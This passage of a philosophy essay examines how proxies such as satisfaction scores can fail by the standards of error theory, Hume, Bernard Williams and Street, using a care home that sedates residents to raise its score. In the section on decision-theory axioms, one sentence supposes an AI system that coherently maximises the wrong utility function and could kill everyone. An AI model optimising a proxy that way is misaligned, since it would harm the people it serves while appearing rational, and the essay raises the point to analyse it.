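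On the usual reading of Mackie, then, "sedating the residents is wrong" is false and "sedating them is not wrong" is true, but it does not follow that sedating them is permissible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the second claim is true in the way that "my dog is not a unicorn" is true. If the theory covers all value judgments, it is also false that the lively home is better than the sedated one, that it is worse, and that the two are equally good. We make the same error whichever home we praise, so the error gives us no ranking by which a proxy could fail.

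Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, disputes this reading. By his count, Mackie describes his main thesis 46 times as the claim that there are no *objective* values, and never denies that there are moral values. Mackie also spends the second half of the book developing a moral theory, which would be strange if he thought every moral claim was false. Berker concludes that Mackie believed in moral values but thought they depend on people's concerns.

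Mackie did accept that evaluations can be true or false when they judge something against a definite enough standard (quoted in Finlay 2008, *The Error in the Error Theory*). He denied only that the standard could have authority over people regardless of what they want. Finlay agrees with him about authority but thinks that ordinary moral claims can still be true. People once assumed that water was an element, but that didn't make everything they said about water false. In the same way, people may assume that morality has absolute authority without this being part of what "wrong" means.

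The dispute over what Mackie meant matters less for the care home than what these positions share. On all of them we can truly say that the home falls short of what its owners want, but none gives a manager who doesn't share the owners' aims a reason to care.

### What could replace moral talk

In *The "Now What" Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz (2014) imagines an error theorist named Errol, whose friend Rachel is watching a news report about a serial killer. She asks him whether it isn't awful. The murders repel Errol, but he believes that nothing is really awful in the sense she means.

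Error theorists have offered Errol several kinds of advice. Conservationists say he should agree and believe it, and keep his error theory for philosophical discussion. Lutz objects that Errol would then hold contradictory beliefs. Abolitionists say he should drop moral language, as chemists dropped talk of phlogiston, but this may end the friendship. Fictionalists say he should treat morality as a story and play along with it. Lutz argues that if the story keeps Errol from stealing, he is like a theatergoer who runs onto the stage to save the princess.

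Lutz prefers substitution, in which Errol replaces the belief that murder is wrong with the belief that he disapproves of murder. He can go on saying "murder is wrong", but he will mean something else by it. Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Expressivists*, would have him use the same words to express his attitudes instead.

Lutz's proposal revives simple subjectivism as a reform. Because it makes no claim about what people mean now, it avoids the objection that simple subjectivism misdescribes their disagreements. But if Errol's new judgments report only his disapproval, they can be wrong only when he is mistaken about whether he disapproves.

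Williams's *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism* leaves more room for error. He addresses people who think that all claims about what anyone ought to do or believe are untrue, including claims about prudence. They can still make true statements about what they want and what would bring it about. Williams suggests that they first decide what they want moral talk to promote, such as everyone's happiness, and then use "wrong" for whatever promotes it poorly. A manager who wanted moral talk to promote everyone's happiness and called the sedatives right could be mistaken, because the sedatives might make people less happy overall.

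So desires can serve as a standard even for an error theorist, and if the owners' desires rank the possible homes, a proxy can fail by that ranking. The error theorist cannot add that anyone ought to satisfy those desires, or that the owners' desires should count for more than the manager's. Williams accepts that the choice of standard may be arbitrary in this sense. He thinks that someone who wants a thing and knows how to get it is unlikely to demand a further reason before acting.

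The standard would still weaken if error theorists stopped wanting things. Guy Kahane has argued that people who came to believe that nothing has value would stop caring about many things they once valued. Williams replies that the growing number of philosophers who accept error theory do not seem to have lost their desires. This is some evidence against Kahane's prediction, though it is thin, as Williams more or less admits.

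Dines objects on different grounds. He thinks we cannot do without an ethical point of view, and he doubts that substitution is consistent with the reasons people give for a universal error theory. If Errol may legitimately go on judging murder by his deepest commitments, perhaps ethical thinking was never as defective as the theory implied.

### Disliking an outcome without being right about it

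Supporters of these views can fairly say that nobody needs to be correct to object. The daughter can hate what the home has done to her mother, complain to the owners and move her mother somewhere else. *Moral subjectivism and moral knowledge*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, makes a similar point about friendship. A man need not like his friends less because others don't like them, since there is no fact about who is likable that the others have seen and he has missed.

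The comparison is less helpful when people make demands on one another. The man does not insist that strangers befriend his friends. The daughter wants the manager to change how he runs the home, and in the case of informed contentment she may want her mother to live in a way her mother has considered and rejected. If the manager asks why her dislike should outweigh Edith's contentment, she can describe the life she dislikes and hope he comes to dislike it too, but she cannot tell him that he has overlooked its badness. She can also ask herself whether her distaste for television is just snobbery and whether she likes having it, but not whether it is correct.

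A thought experiment of R. M. Hare's bears on this loss. Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values built into it and one in which those values have been annihilated. People in both go on caring about the same things, and Hare could see no difference between the worlds. Mackie replied that in the first world something validates some of people's concerns, and people could acquire a new concern just by finding something out. In the second, they would have to develop a new feeling.

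In the first world, Edith might discover that the garden was worth wanting. In the second, a program that taught her to want the garden again would give her a new feeling, just as the program that taught her to expect little did. The daughter could point out that her program needs no sedative, but this would persuade only people who already object to sedatives.

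## Mistakes of fact and mistakes about means in Hume's account

Edith approves of her home partly because nobody has told her about the canceled physiotherapy. Simple subjectivism still counts her approval, but the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume offers a way to discount it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argues that a desire can't be true or false, but he allows that we can criticize a desire when it rests on a false belief. Many proxy failures then count as ordinary mistakes.

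### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume was attacking the old idea that reason and passion fight for control of us and that reason ought to win. By "passions" he meant what we now call emotions, feelings and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. Hume thought reason had two functions, tracing relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovering causes and effects. Neither moves us to act unless we already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we care about neither.

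So reason alone cannot produce an action. Hume infers that it cannot resist a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason has none. In *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, Pigden explains that a former smoker who refuses a cigarette is moved by a calm desire for a long life, together with the belief that smoking can kill, though she may think that her reason has defeated her desire to smoke.

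Hume next argues that a passion cannot be false. A belief can be false because it represents something, which may not be as the belief represents it. A passion, Hume claims, represents nothing. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. This is hard to accept as it stands, since people are usually angry with someone about something. But his conclusion can hold even if passions are about things. A resident who wants to be in the garden is not claiming that she is there, so finding her in the lounge does not show that her desire was false.

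Hume concludes that we can call a passion unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it may lead us to choose means that won't achieve our end, because we have misjudged causes and effects. For example, one resident might be angry about a theft that never happened, and another might take a useless tonic to strengthen her legs. Even then, Hume adds, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith says such criticisms depend on failures of theoretical reason, which is reasoning about what is the case rather than what to do.

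From this follows Hume's most notorious claim, that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to want the whole world destroyed sooner than have his finger scratched. He says the same about choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, and about preferring what he admits is his lesser good. Pigden adds the condition "unless that preference is based on a false belief", which Hume has just stated and does not repeat. Hume can therefore criticize a man's preference for the world's destruction if it rests on his expecting to live on comfortably afterward. But a man who knows what the destruction would involve and still prefers it has made no mistake, because reason applies only to beliefs, and his are true.

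Hume is not defending the man. Millican, in *Hume*, warns against reading Hume's related remark that reason is "the slave of the passions" as moral skepticism. Hume thought that some characters deserve approval and others don't. He explained moral approval as what people feel when they look beyond their own interests to a more general point of view. From that point of view, the man would seem monstrous, even though he has all his facts right.

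### Desires that depend on beliefs

Hume imagines wanting a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. If someone convinces him that it doesn't, he writes, "my longing ceases". Similarly, he may want to do something only as a means to something else, and when he learns that it won't work, he becomes indifferent to the action.

These are derived desires, which a person has only because she believes that their objects will bring about, or amount to, something else she wants. Underived desires don't depend on such a belief. Examples are the love of life, resentment and kindness to children, which Hume calls instincts.

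The words "or amount to" cover cases in which the object isn't a cause of what the person wants. Pigden wants to get to work without increasing his carbon footprint, and cycling is a means to that. He also wants to have a good time tonight, and he thinks seeing a Batman film would amount to having one, rather than cause it. His desire to cycle and his desire to see the film can each rest on a mistake, since the road may be closed or the film may bore him.

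Hume predicts that a derived desire will disappear as soon as we correct the belief behind it. This is too optimistic, because people keep up habits that have lost their purpose, and a care home may keep trying to raise a score after its owners have stopped trusting that score. To explain mistakes, we need to say that the false belief counts against the desire even if the desire persists.

### Petrol and gin

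Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), makes this point with an example. (He is not the Williams who wanted error theorists to redefine "wrong".) A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it?

If a man drinks petrol because he believes it is gin, his desire for gin helps to explain why. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and we would naturally say that he only thinks he has one. Bernard Williams accepts this and generalizes it. On his rule, a desire gives someone no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that doing it would help satisfy the desire.

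The rule has two parts because we can describe the man's desire in two ways. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he wants it only because he thinks it is gin. If he wants gin, there is nothing wrong with his desire, but this bottle won't satisfy it. Either way his belief is mistaken, and we can say so without deciding whether gin is good for him or worth wanting. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) gives a similar example, in which a woman adds vermouth and olives to white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. Her action makes sense given what she believes, and only her factual judgment needs correcting.

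Bernard Williams calls a reason "internal" if it depends on something in the agent's "subjective motivational set". The set includes her desires, and also her loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. Like the man with the petrol, she can believe that she has an internal reason when she doesn't. She can also have one without knowing it, because she doesn't know a fact that would move her if she did. Williams adds that the fact must bear fairly closely on what she is doing. Otherwise we would say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew.

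### How a false belief reverses a ranking

Suppose Edith can spend her mornings either resting in the warm lounge or doing physiotherapy. She cares about her comfort and how well she will be able to walk next year. She scores each out of 10 and counts a point of mobility as worth two points of comfort, so she values a routine at *c* + 2*m*, where *c* is comfort and *m* is mobility. The manager has told her that rest will preserve her strength almost as well as exercise, which is false.

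| Routine | Comfort | Mobility she expects | Total she expects | Mobility she would get | Total she would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 9 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| Physiotherapy | 5 | 7 | 19 | 7 | 19 |

Edith chooses rest, which she expects to be better by 21 to 19. If she knew the facts, she would choose physiotherapy, which is better by 19 to 11. Her ends and the weights she gives them are the same in both calculations.

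Some false beliefs do no harm. If resting would leave her with a mobility of 5.5, the manager would still have exaggerated, but rest would total 20 and remain the better choice.

The manager's claim would lead only some residents to choose wrongly. Suppose a resident counts a point of mobility as worth *w* points of comfort. If she believes the manager, she expects 9 + 6*w* from rest and 5 + 7*w* from physiotherapy, so she will choose physiotherapy only if *w* is more than 4. If she knows the truth, she expects 9 + *w* from rest and 5 + 7*w* from physiotherapy, so she will choose physiotherapy if *w* is more than 2/3. The false claim therefore changes the decision only for residents whose *w* is between 2/3 and 4, who make a mistake by their own standard. A resident whose *w* is 1/2 will choose rest whether or not she believes the manager. Hume's account gives us no way to call her weighting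 a mistake, even if we think she cares too little about walking.

### Proxies as beliefs about means

The care home owners' desire for a high satisfaction score is probably derived from their desire for the residents to live well and their belief that raising the score will bring this about. If that belief is false, they have chosen insufficient means, just as the resident with the tonic has.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a private case with the same structure. Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She pursues harmony because she thinks her mother will gradually become less overbearing if they stop quarreling. But harmony will never have this effect, and Amelia can get what she wants only by standing up to her mother. Hubin distinguishes her ends, which are the things she values in themselves, from her pursuits,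 which include everything she sets out to achieve. Harmony is one of her pursuits, and here it is also a proxy. She could become very good at keeping the peace without getting any closer to a healthy relationship.

The target for doctors' appointments failed in a similar way. The government believed that paying for prompt appointments would improve access, and overlooked how practices might respond. In each of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect, a regulator can make a mistake because it believes something false about the metric, such as that luck played no part in a high score.

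Such a belief can be true at first and become false later. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an optimizer who believes that more happiness will improve things is right until the slack in the budget runs out.

So even the strictest subjectivist can explain many textbook proxy failures. She can tell the minister that his policy was a mistake because it did not bring about what he himself wanted, without claiming that anything is worth wanting.

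But she can't explain all of them as mistakes. A regulator may know that a target is imperfect and use it because the alternatives are worse. If practices game it about as much as she expected, patients will get less than they might have had, by her own standard, even though she hasn't misjudged anything. A false belief can also be sensible. Hubin notes that if Amelia has no evidence against her plan, following it is no sign of irrationality. It is still the wrong plan, because when she asks for advice she wants to know what will help.

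A proxy can also become an end. The minister who cares only about the published figure wants it for itself, and he will still want it even if we show him that patients are waiting longer. On Hume's account, whether someone who pursues a number has made a mistake depends on whether he wants it for the sake of something else.

### The four cases again

In the misreport case, the owners have a false belief about means. They think a higher score shows that the residents are more content, when it shows only that the residents have learned to avoid an awkward conversation.

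Concealment now counts as a failure by the residents' own standard. Edith may believe that she grew weak from age and nothing could have prevented it, and that her children have stopped visiting because they are busy. Her contentment then rests on false beliefs, and we can discount it without appealing to anyone else's values. If she has never thought about physiotherapy, she may have no false belief about it, but Bernard Williams's account still applies. She wants to walk, so she has a reason to ask for physiotherapy, even though she doesn't know that the home canceled it. This verdict requires her to have some desire or commitment that the truth bears on. If she cares about neither walking nor being told the truth, the concealment has not frustrated anything she wants.

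This account gives few grounds for criticizing reshaping. The residents know about the sedative and the program, so their preference for warmth, meals and television does not rest on ignorance of them. It may rest on some other false belief, for example if the program taught them that going into the garden is dangerous. Their old desires may also survive. When someone insists that he has no interest in his health and we tell him he has reason to take his medicine, we may be thinking, as Bernard Williams puts it, that "really at some level he must want to be well". A resident who still wants to go outside, even if the sedative masks that desire, has a reason to refuse it.

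If the old desires are gone, we can use the account to criticize the program only by appealing to the ends the residents had before it began. Changing a person's ends can be good for her by her own standards, so the program isn't bad just because it was meant to change theirs. Hubin supposes that Amelia can never have a healthy relationship with her mother but will keep wasting effort on it as long as she wants one. Her other ends then give her a reason to get rid of that desire. Likewise, a resident who will never walk again might be better off if she stopped longing for the garden. The residents of this home had no such reason to be sedated, and two years ago the idea would have appalled them. But the life they have now suits their present ends, and Hume gives us no reason to prefer the earlier ones.

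Bernard Williams thinks that we can acquire or lose desires by vividly imagining what something would be like, and that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". If the residents would want the garden again after picturing an afternoon in it, we might say that they already have a reason to go there. But there may be no definite answer to whether picturing it is deliberation or a second program of reshaping.

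In the case of informed contentment, the residents hold no relevant false beliefs and have chosen effective means to what they want, so they have made no mistake that Hume could identify. The home may still have failed its owners if they hoped for a livelier place.

### Whether anything requires us to take the means

Suppose the owners learn that the score no longer reflects how the residents live, but keep pursuing it out of inertia. They no longer have any false belief, so neither of Hume's two criticisms applies. Yet something still seems wrong with how they are acting, not just with the results.

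Korsgaard distinguishes mistakes, such as taking vinegar for vodka, from true practical irrationality, which means violating a principle of practical reason. The owners violate the principle that we should take the means to our ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that this principle binds us only if there are also principles that determine which ends we should adopt. Hume offers no such principles.

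She also doubts that Hume can treat taking the means to one's ends as a requirement. On her reading, which Hubin quotes, Hume identifies a person's ends with what the person wants most, and judges this by what the person does. But then nobody can fail to pursue their ends, and a principle that nobody can violate cannot guide anyone. Hubin illustrates the problem with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what will happen anyway. When asked to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and delays the order until the sun is due to set that evening. Similarly, if the owners' ends were whatever they actually pursued, no score they pursued could be a failed proxy for those ends.

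Korsgaard thinks that Hume's followers turn advice into prediction even without this assumption. If "you ought to see a dentist" means only that you would want to go if you understood the consequences, saying it is like saying that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume accepted the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never says whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, observes that philosophers now call someone a "Humean" who thinks all practical reasoning is about how to satisfy the desires we already have. But Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, lists Millgram, Korsgaard and Jean Hampton among those who read Hume as a skeptic who denied that reason can guide action. Hume's remark about preferring one's own lesser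 good supports the skeptical reading, as does his argument that passions represent nothing, although he left that argument out of his later book on morals. Kong rejects the skeptical reading.

Hubin argues that modern Humeans, whatever Hume himself thought, don't have to infer people's ends from their behavior. For example, Amelia often says things that start a quarrel with her mother, but she doesn't want to quarrel. She can therefore have a reason to stop, based on her own ends, and fail to act on it. Hubin adds that Hume could hardly have believed that conduct reveals our ends, since Hume says that we sometimes choose means that won't achieve them.

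Hubin borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain why ends need no justification of their own. A law is valid if it meets the tests set by the basic rule of its legal system. The basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, and it has its role only because people accept it. Similarly, an action is rationally advisable for someone if it promotes what they value for its own sake, and their valuing it is just a fact about them. Hubin admits this makes rational advisability less impressive than some philosophers would like, and he would urge Nazis to act against the reasons their own values give them.

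In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay questions the principle itself. He argues that a satisfactory version must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can violate, and that no version meets both conditions. If he is right, Humeans need not explain where the principle gets its authority.

Korsgaard's objection weakens Hume's theory of rationality more than it weakens his account as a source of standards for outcomes. The owners wanted residents who live well and have sedated ones, so things have gone badly by the owners' own ends, even if no principle of reason requires them to do anything about it. However, an austere Humean may be unable to say that the owners are irrational to carry on.

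Her account of rationalization raises a practical difficulty, though. Korsgaard thinks an addict usually loses control of himself and then tells himself that just this once heroin will do no harm, rather than taking it because addiction has clouded his judgment about what will make him happy. Similarly, a manager who wants his bonus may believe in the score because he wants it to rise. The belief is false, as Hume's account requires, but showing the manager better evidence may not change what he does.

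### Ends that nothing can fault

Suppose instead that the owners have worse ends. They want only quiet residents and low bills, and they have all their facts right. The sedative is then an excellent means, and on Hume's account they have made no mistake.

Bernard Williams accepts this consequence. He discusses Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however carefully he thought it over. His family may still say that there is a reason for him to join. Williams believes that such claims about "external" reasons, which don't depend on the person's motives, are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. A critic can sensibly call someone cruel or selfish, but Williams calls it "bluff"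 to add that the person is irrational when nothing in the person's own motives supports the charge.

Hubin replies that the objection begs the question. Humeans hold that ultimate ends are not in themselves open to rational criticism, so asking them to provide such criticism is asking them to give up their theory. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the theory is inadequate just because it doesn't provide that criticism. It is less helpful to someone who already believes that people make mistakes about what to value and wants to know what those mistakes are.

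Humeans can also point out that we seldom know that an end doesn't rest on a false belief. The owners may want quiet because they suppose that people of Edith's age no longer notice whether anyone talks to them. If they spent a week in the lounge, they might stop wanting quiet. Many ends that look ultimate probably depend on assumptions like this, so Hume's account may apply to more ends than the scratched finger suggests. But it would be luck if every ugly end rested on a false belief, and the account gives us no reason to expect it.

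The woman who regrets admiring a cruel teacher may have believed that his harshness helped his pupils learn. If it did not, Hume's account can identify her mistake. But if she knew exactly what he did to the children and admired him anyway, neither of Hume's two criticisms gives her grounds for saying she was wrong. Her admiration may have conflicted with a hatred of cruelty everywhere else in her life, which might give her something to correct, but that conflict is neither a false belief nor a poor choice of means.

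## Incoherence among a person's own values

The woman who admired the cruel teacher may have had all her facts right, but her admiration conflicted with her hatred of cruelty. The philosopher Sharon Street builds her theory of value, Humean constructivism, on conflicts like this one. Like Hume, she denies that reason gives anyone their ultimate ends. But she thinks we can test each of a person's values against the others, so a value can be mistaken because it clashes with the rest.

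### What follows from a person's values

Street equates valuing something with judging that one has a reason to promote it. On her 2008 definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) calls this standpoint the practical point of view. A value judgment is true if it follows from within that point of view, given the non-normative facts, those that don't themselves concern what is good or what anyone should do.

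Street bases the rules for what follows from a person's values on what it is to value something. If those rules held regardless of anyone's attitudes, she would be a realist about them. Berker's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, reconstructs her argument. Suppose a man judges that he must get to Rome immediately and that flying is the only way. Street thinks he can't also judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that he has no reason at all to board a plane. If he sincerely denies having any such reason, he doesn't really think he must get to Rome. Street concludes that even if he doesn't know that flying is the only way, he still has a reason to fly by his own standards, because his judgment about Rome commits him to whatever getting there requires. "Your very own normative judgment says so," she writes, in a passage quoted in Sankaran's *Two Essays on Constructivism*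 (2014).

A Humean can criticize care home owners who knowingly keep pursuing a useless score out of inertia. If the owners still want the residents to live well, then by their own values they are wrong to think they have no reason to stop.

Street's example of a mistake is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. On Street's view, Ann has a reason to buy one. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, agree that Ann ought to buy it but object to how Street reaches that conclusion. Ann is thinking about grass and calculators, not about herself, so her reasoning ends in a decision to buy a calculator, not in the claim that she has a reason to buy one. They propose that "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if that decision follows from her plans and beliefs.

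Few decisions follow as strictly as Ann's. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, Texas, could drive, take the bus, hitchhike or walk. For such cases, Schwartz and Velasco suggest ranking the options by how well they satisfy the person's values. Ranking them requires knowing how much each value matters to the person, not just that the values are consistent.

Street also has to explain what determines what a person's value judgments commit her to. If Edith's own opinion determined this, she could declare that wanting to walk gives her no reason to do physiotherapy, and she would be right. But if something other than people's attitudes determined it, Street would have reintroduced an independent standard. Sankaran proposes that the deliberations of Edith's community determine what her judgments commit her to. Edith can then be wrong, but her mistakes no longer depend on her attitudes alone.

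### A judgment that fails by its holder's own lights

Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, gives the example of Laura, who thinks the bluefin tuna in a dish is a reason to order it. If she thinks this only because she doesn't know that bluefin tuna is endangered, she has made a mistake of fact that Hume could also identify.

But suppose Laura knows that the species is endangered and believes that nobody should order endangered animals. She simply fails to connect the two when the waiter arrives. We can set out her position in three steps:

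- She judges that she should not order a dish containing an endangered species.
- This dish contains one, as she knows.
- She judges that she has good reason to order it, and no reason not to.

The first two commit Laura to rejecting the third. Her mistake is that her judgment about the dish conflicts with a principle she already holds. She has no false belief about tuna, and ordering the dish is an effective way to get it.

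Hopster adds a case in which Laura's parents always ordered the dish, so she has never considered that the tuna might be a reason not to order it. If she values being imaginative about her choices, she can later blame herself for not having thought of this. Few people have checked all their values against one another, so mistakes like these are probably common.

Whether Laura is mistaken depends on what she already cares about. Her acquaintance Louis believes that nobody has reason to order bluefin tuna. He is right about Laura only if something in her own outlook supports his view, whether or not she has noticed it. If she didn't care about endangered species, and nothing else she valued counted against ordering the tuna, she would not be making a mistake by ordering it.

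### Which value gives way

An inconsistency shows that something has to change, but not what. Berker illustrates this with Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If a conclusive reason for an end always gave a conclusive reason to take the necessary means, Beth would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it.

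According to Street, the deeper judgment prevails. A judgment is deeper the more strongly the person holds it and the more central it is to everything else she values. Beth's wish to live is much deeper than her wish for chili, so she should not eat the chili. Similarly, if the woman's hatred of cruelty has shaped how she works, votes and raises her children, while her admiration for the teacher has affected little else in her life, the admiration is her mistake.

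Berker objects that this rule doesn't come from the nature of valuing. Street replies that we are asking about Beth's reasons, and that Beth should in an important sense be identified with her strongest and most central values. Berker answers that saying a person's identity determines her reasons requires a further value judgment.

The objection matters in practice because people sometimes come to think that their deepest values were mistaken. When the woman first had misgivings about the teacher, her admiration may have been at the center of her life and the misgivings faint. By Street's rule, the misgivings would then have been the mistake, but the woman would probably say that they were her first correct judgment about the teacher.

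### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Ann's mistake concerns the calculator. If counting blades of grass fits everything else she values, we can't say on Street's theory that she is wrong to value it. Ann could correct all her mistakes and still spend the rest of her life counting grass. Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for people who hold very strange values but make no mistake by their own standards.

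Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) is about an eccentric man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, even though the man knows exactly what the operation will be like.

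Street argues that he seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. If his indifference ends when Tuesday begins, he wakes up horrified at what he has arranged, and his earlier and later selves each try to undo the other's plans. This is more like a conflict between two people than a single set of mistaken preferences. If he instead stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he is the man Street calls Indy, who meets his Tuesday pains with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Indy feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it as other people would, so his choice to have pain on Tuesdays looks fairly sensible.

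A philosophy blogger replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this makes the case too easy. Indy's choices may reflect a difference in how pain feels to him rather than a preference about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To remove this difference, the blogger has Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will have been brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

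The blogger is right that Indy seemed reasonable mostly because he didn't suffer. But someone who chooses the worse suffering can still be coherent, so Street can deny that he is mistaken. The example counts against her theory only if we are more confident that he is mistaken than that the theory is true.

### Whether the eccentrics refute the theory

Many critics are confident that a coherent eccentric is mistaken when he harms other people. Allan Gibbard imagines a coherent Caligula who knows all the relevant facts, has thought everything through and still wants to torture people for fun. On Street's theory, Caligula's judgment that he has reason to torture them is correct. The critics think the judgment is obviously incorrect and conclude that the theory is false. Hopster quotes Michael Bratman, who finds it plausible that our ordinary thinking about reasons fits Gibbard's view.

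Street accepts that a fully coherent Caligula would not be mistaken. Her description of the practical point of view is purely formal, including only what is involved in valuing anything at all, so she could find him mistaken only by adding a value he doesn't hold. Korsgaard thinks this is unnecessary, because anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to the moral law, so Caligula can't be coherent. Street doubts that morality follows from so little. She also thinks realism has a worse problem. If values were independent of our attitudes, she argues, we would have no assurance that evolution had given us attitudes that match them.

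She adds that Caligula's reason to torture people doesn't give the rest of us a reason to let him. We can condemn him and lock him up on the basis of our own values. This answers the worry that her theory requires tolerance, but the critics also want to say that Caligula is mistaken, and her theory implies that he isn't.

Hopster questions whether ordinary thinking is so firmly against Street. He reviews experiments in which people judge whether at least one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken. In one study, 60 to 85 percent of responses treated robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in this sense, but only 15 percent did so for first-trimester abortion. In another, people tended to say that someone must be mistaken when the disagreement was within their own culture, but they became less inclined to say so as the parties grew more foreign, up to extraterrestrials. People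 may be similarly reluctant to call a perfectly coherent Caligula mistaken, since he may be more like the extraterrestrials than like anyone we know. These findings weaken the claim that common sense refutes Street, but they don't show that Caligula is right. Hopster also suggests that we shouldn't regard the most extreme eccentrics as moral agents. That would explain why we don't argue with them, but it wouldn't identify a mistake in their values.

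### Obeying the axioms

Decision theorists define coherence more exactly, using axioms for preferences such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* to prefer *a* to *c*. They have proved that a person's preferences satisfy a suitable set of these axioms if and only if we can represent her as maximizing some utility function.

As Neth points out, the axioms don't restrict which utility function an agent maximizes, so obeying them may not be a way to do without proxies. A regulator who can't write down her true utility function could obey the axioms and so maximize a utility function without specifying it, but that function might not be her true one. Learning that an AI system obeyed the axioms should not reassure anyone about its safety, because the system "could still kill everyone".

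Maximizing a proxy is one way to satisfy the axioms. If the manager prefers one home to another exactly when its satisfaction score is higher, his preferences are transitive because the scores are numbers. The owners, who care about safety, cost and liveliness, find it harder to be consistent. They may prefer the safe home to the cheap one, the cheap one to the lively one, and the lively one to the safe one. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them transitive, and the axioms give no reason to reverse one rather than another. Street's theory can at least give the owners a reason to keep the preferences that matter most to them, but neither her theory nor the axioms require them to care about liveliness.

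### Values built around a score

On a coherence account, valuing a proxy can therefore be a mistake if it clashes with the person's other values. Suppose the manager is proud of the rising score but took the job because he hated to see old people lonely, and would be ashamed if anyone sedated his mother. If those concerns are deeper than his pride in the score, he is wrong by his own standards to count a home full of sedated residents as a success, and the owners can tell him so without appealing to anyone else's values.

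If the manager cares only about the score, he is in Ann's position. We can criticize his methods, for example if better food would raise the score more than sedation does, but not his devotion to the score.

A person can also become coherent by giving up the wrong value. An owner troubled by the gap between the score and her hopes for the residents can close it by giving up the hopes. As long as those hopes are deeper than her interest in the score, this is a mistake by her own standards. Once they are gone, she may have no values left that count against the score.

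In the reshaping case, the program has done this to the residents, though perhaps not completely. Edith may be content with warmth, meals and television and still think it would be an outrage to drug her sister into wanting nothing more. Unless she sees a relevant difference between her sister's case and her own, her approval of her own treatment conflicts with a judgment she may hold more deeply. A more thorough program would have removed the outrage too, so the better the home is at reshaping its residents, the less their present values can be used to condemn it. Their earlier values do condemn it, but the residents of two years ago are related to the present ones much as Parfit's man on Monday is to the horrified man on Tuesday. On Street's theory, the earlier and present residents each have their own reasons, and neither set of reasons overrides the other.

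In the case of informed contentment, the residents make no mistake if their preference for the armchair fits their other values. Edith's daughter may be mistaken instead. If her belief that people should decide for themselves how to spend their old age is deeper than her dislike of television, she may give up her low opinion of her mother's life when she examines it. If she still holds that opinion, she can go on wishing that her mother wanted more, and can even try to change her mother's mind. But on Street's theory, she can't truly say that her mother already has a reason to want more, because Edith's reasons depend on Edith's values, not her daughter's.

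## Corrected feeling and the ideal observer

Edith's daughter could say more against her mother's life if other people's reactions to it counted for something. They do count in a second account of error, found in Hume's writings on morals and taste. On this account, a person's feeling of approval can go wrong because of her situation, for example because she is too far away or has something to gain. We correct the feeling by asking how a better-placed spectator would respond to the same thing.

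### The general point of view

Hume thought moral approval comes from sympathy, by which he meant our tendency to catch other people's feelings. We can catch a feeling from its signs, such as a cry of pain, or from its causes. Hume writes that seeing the irons heated for an operation would fill him with pity and terror even before the surgeon began. We approve of a generous man because we share the pleasure he gives others.

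Hume raises an objection to this theory in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise*. We sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners. Yet we give the same praise to the same qualities in China as in England. If approval came from sympathy, it seems it should vary with sympathy.

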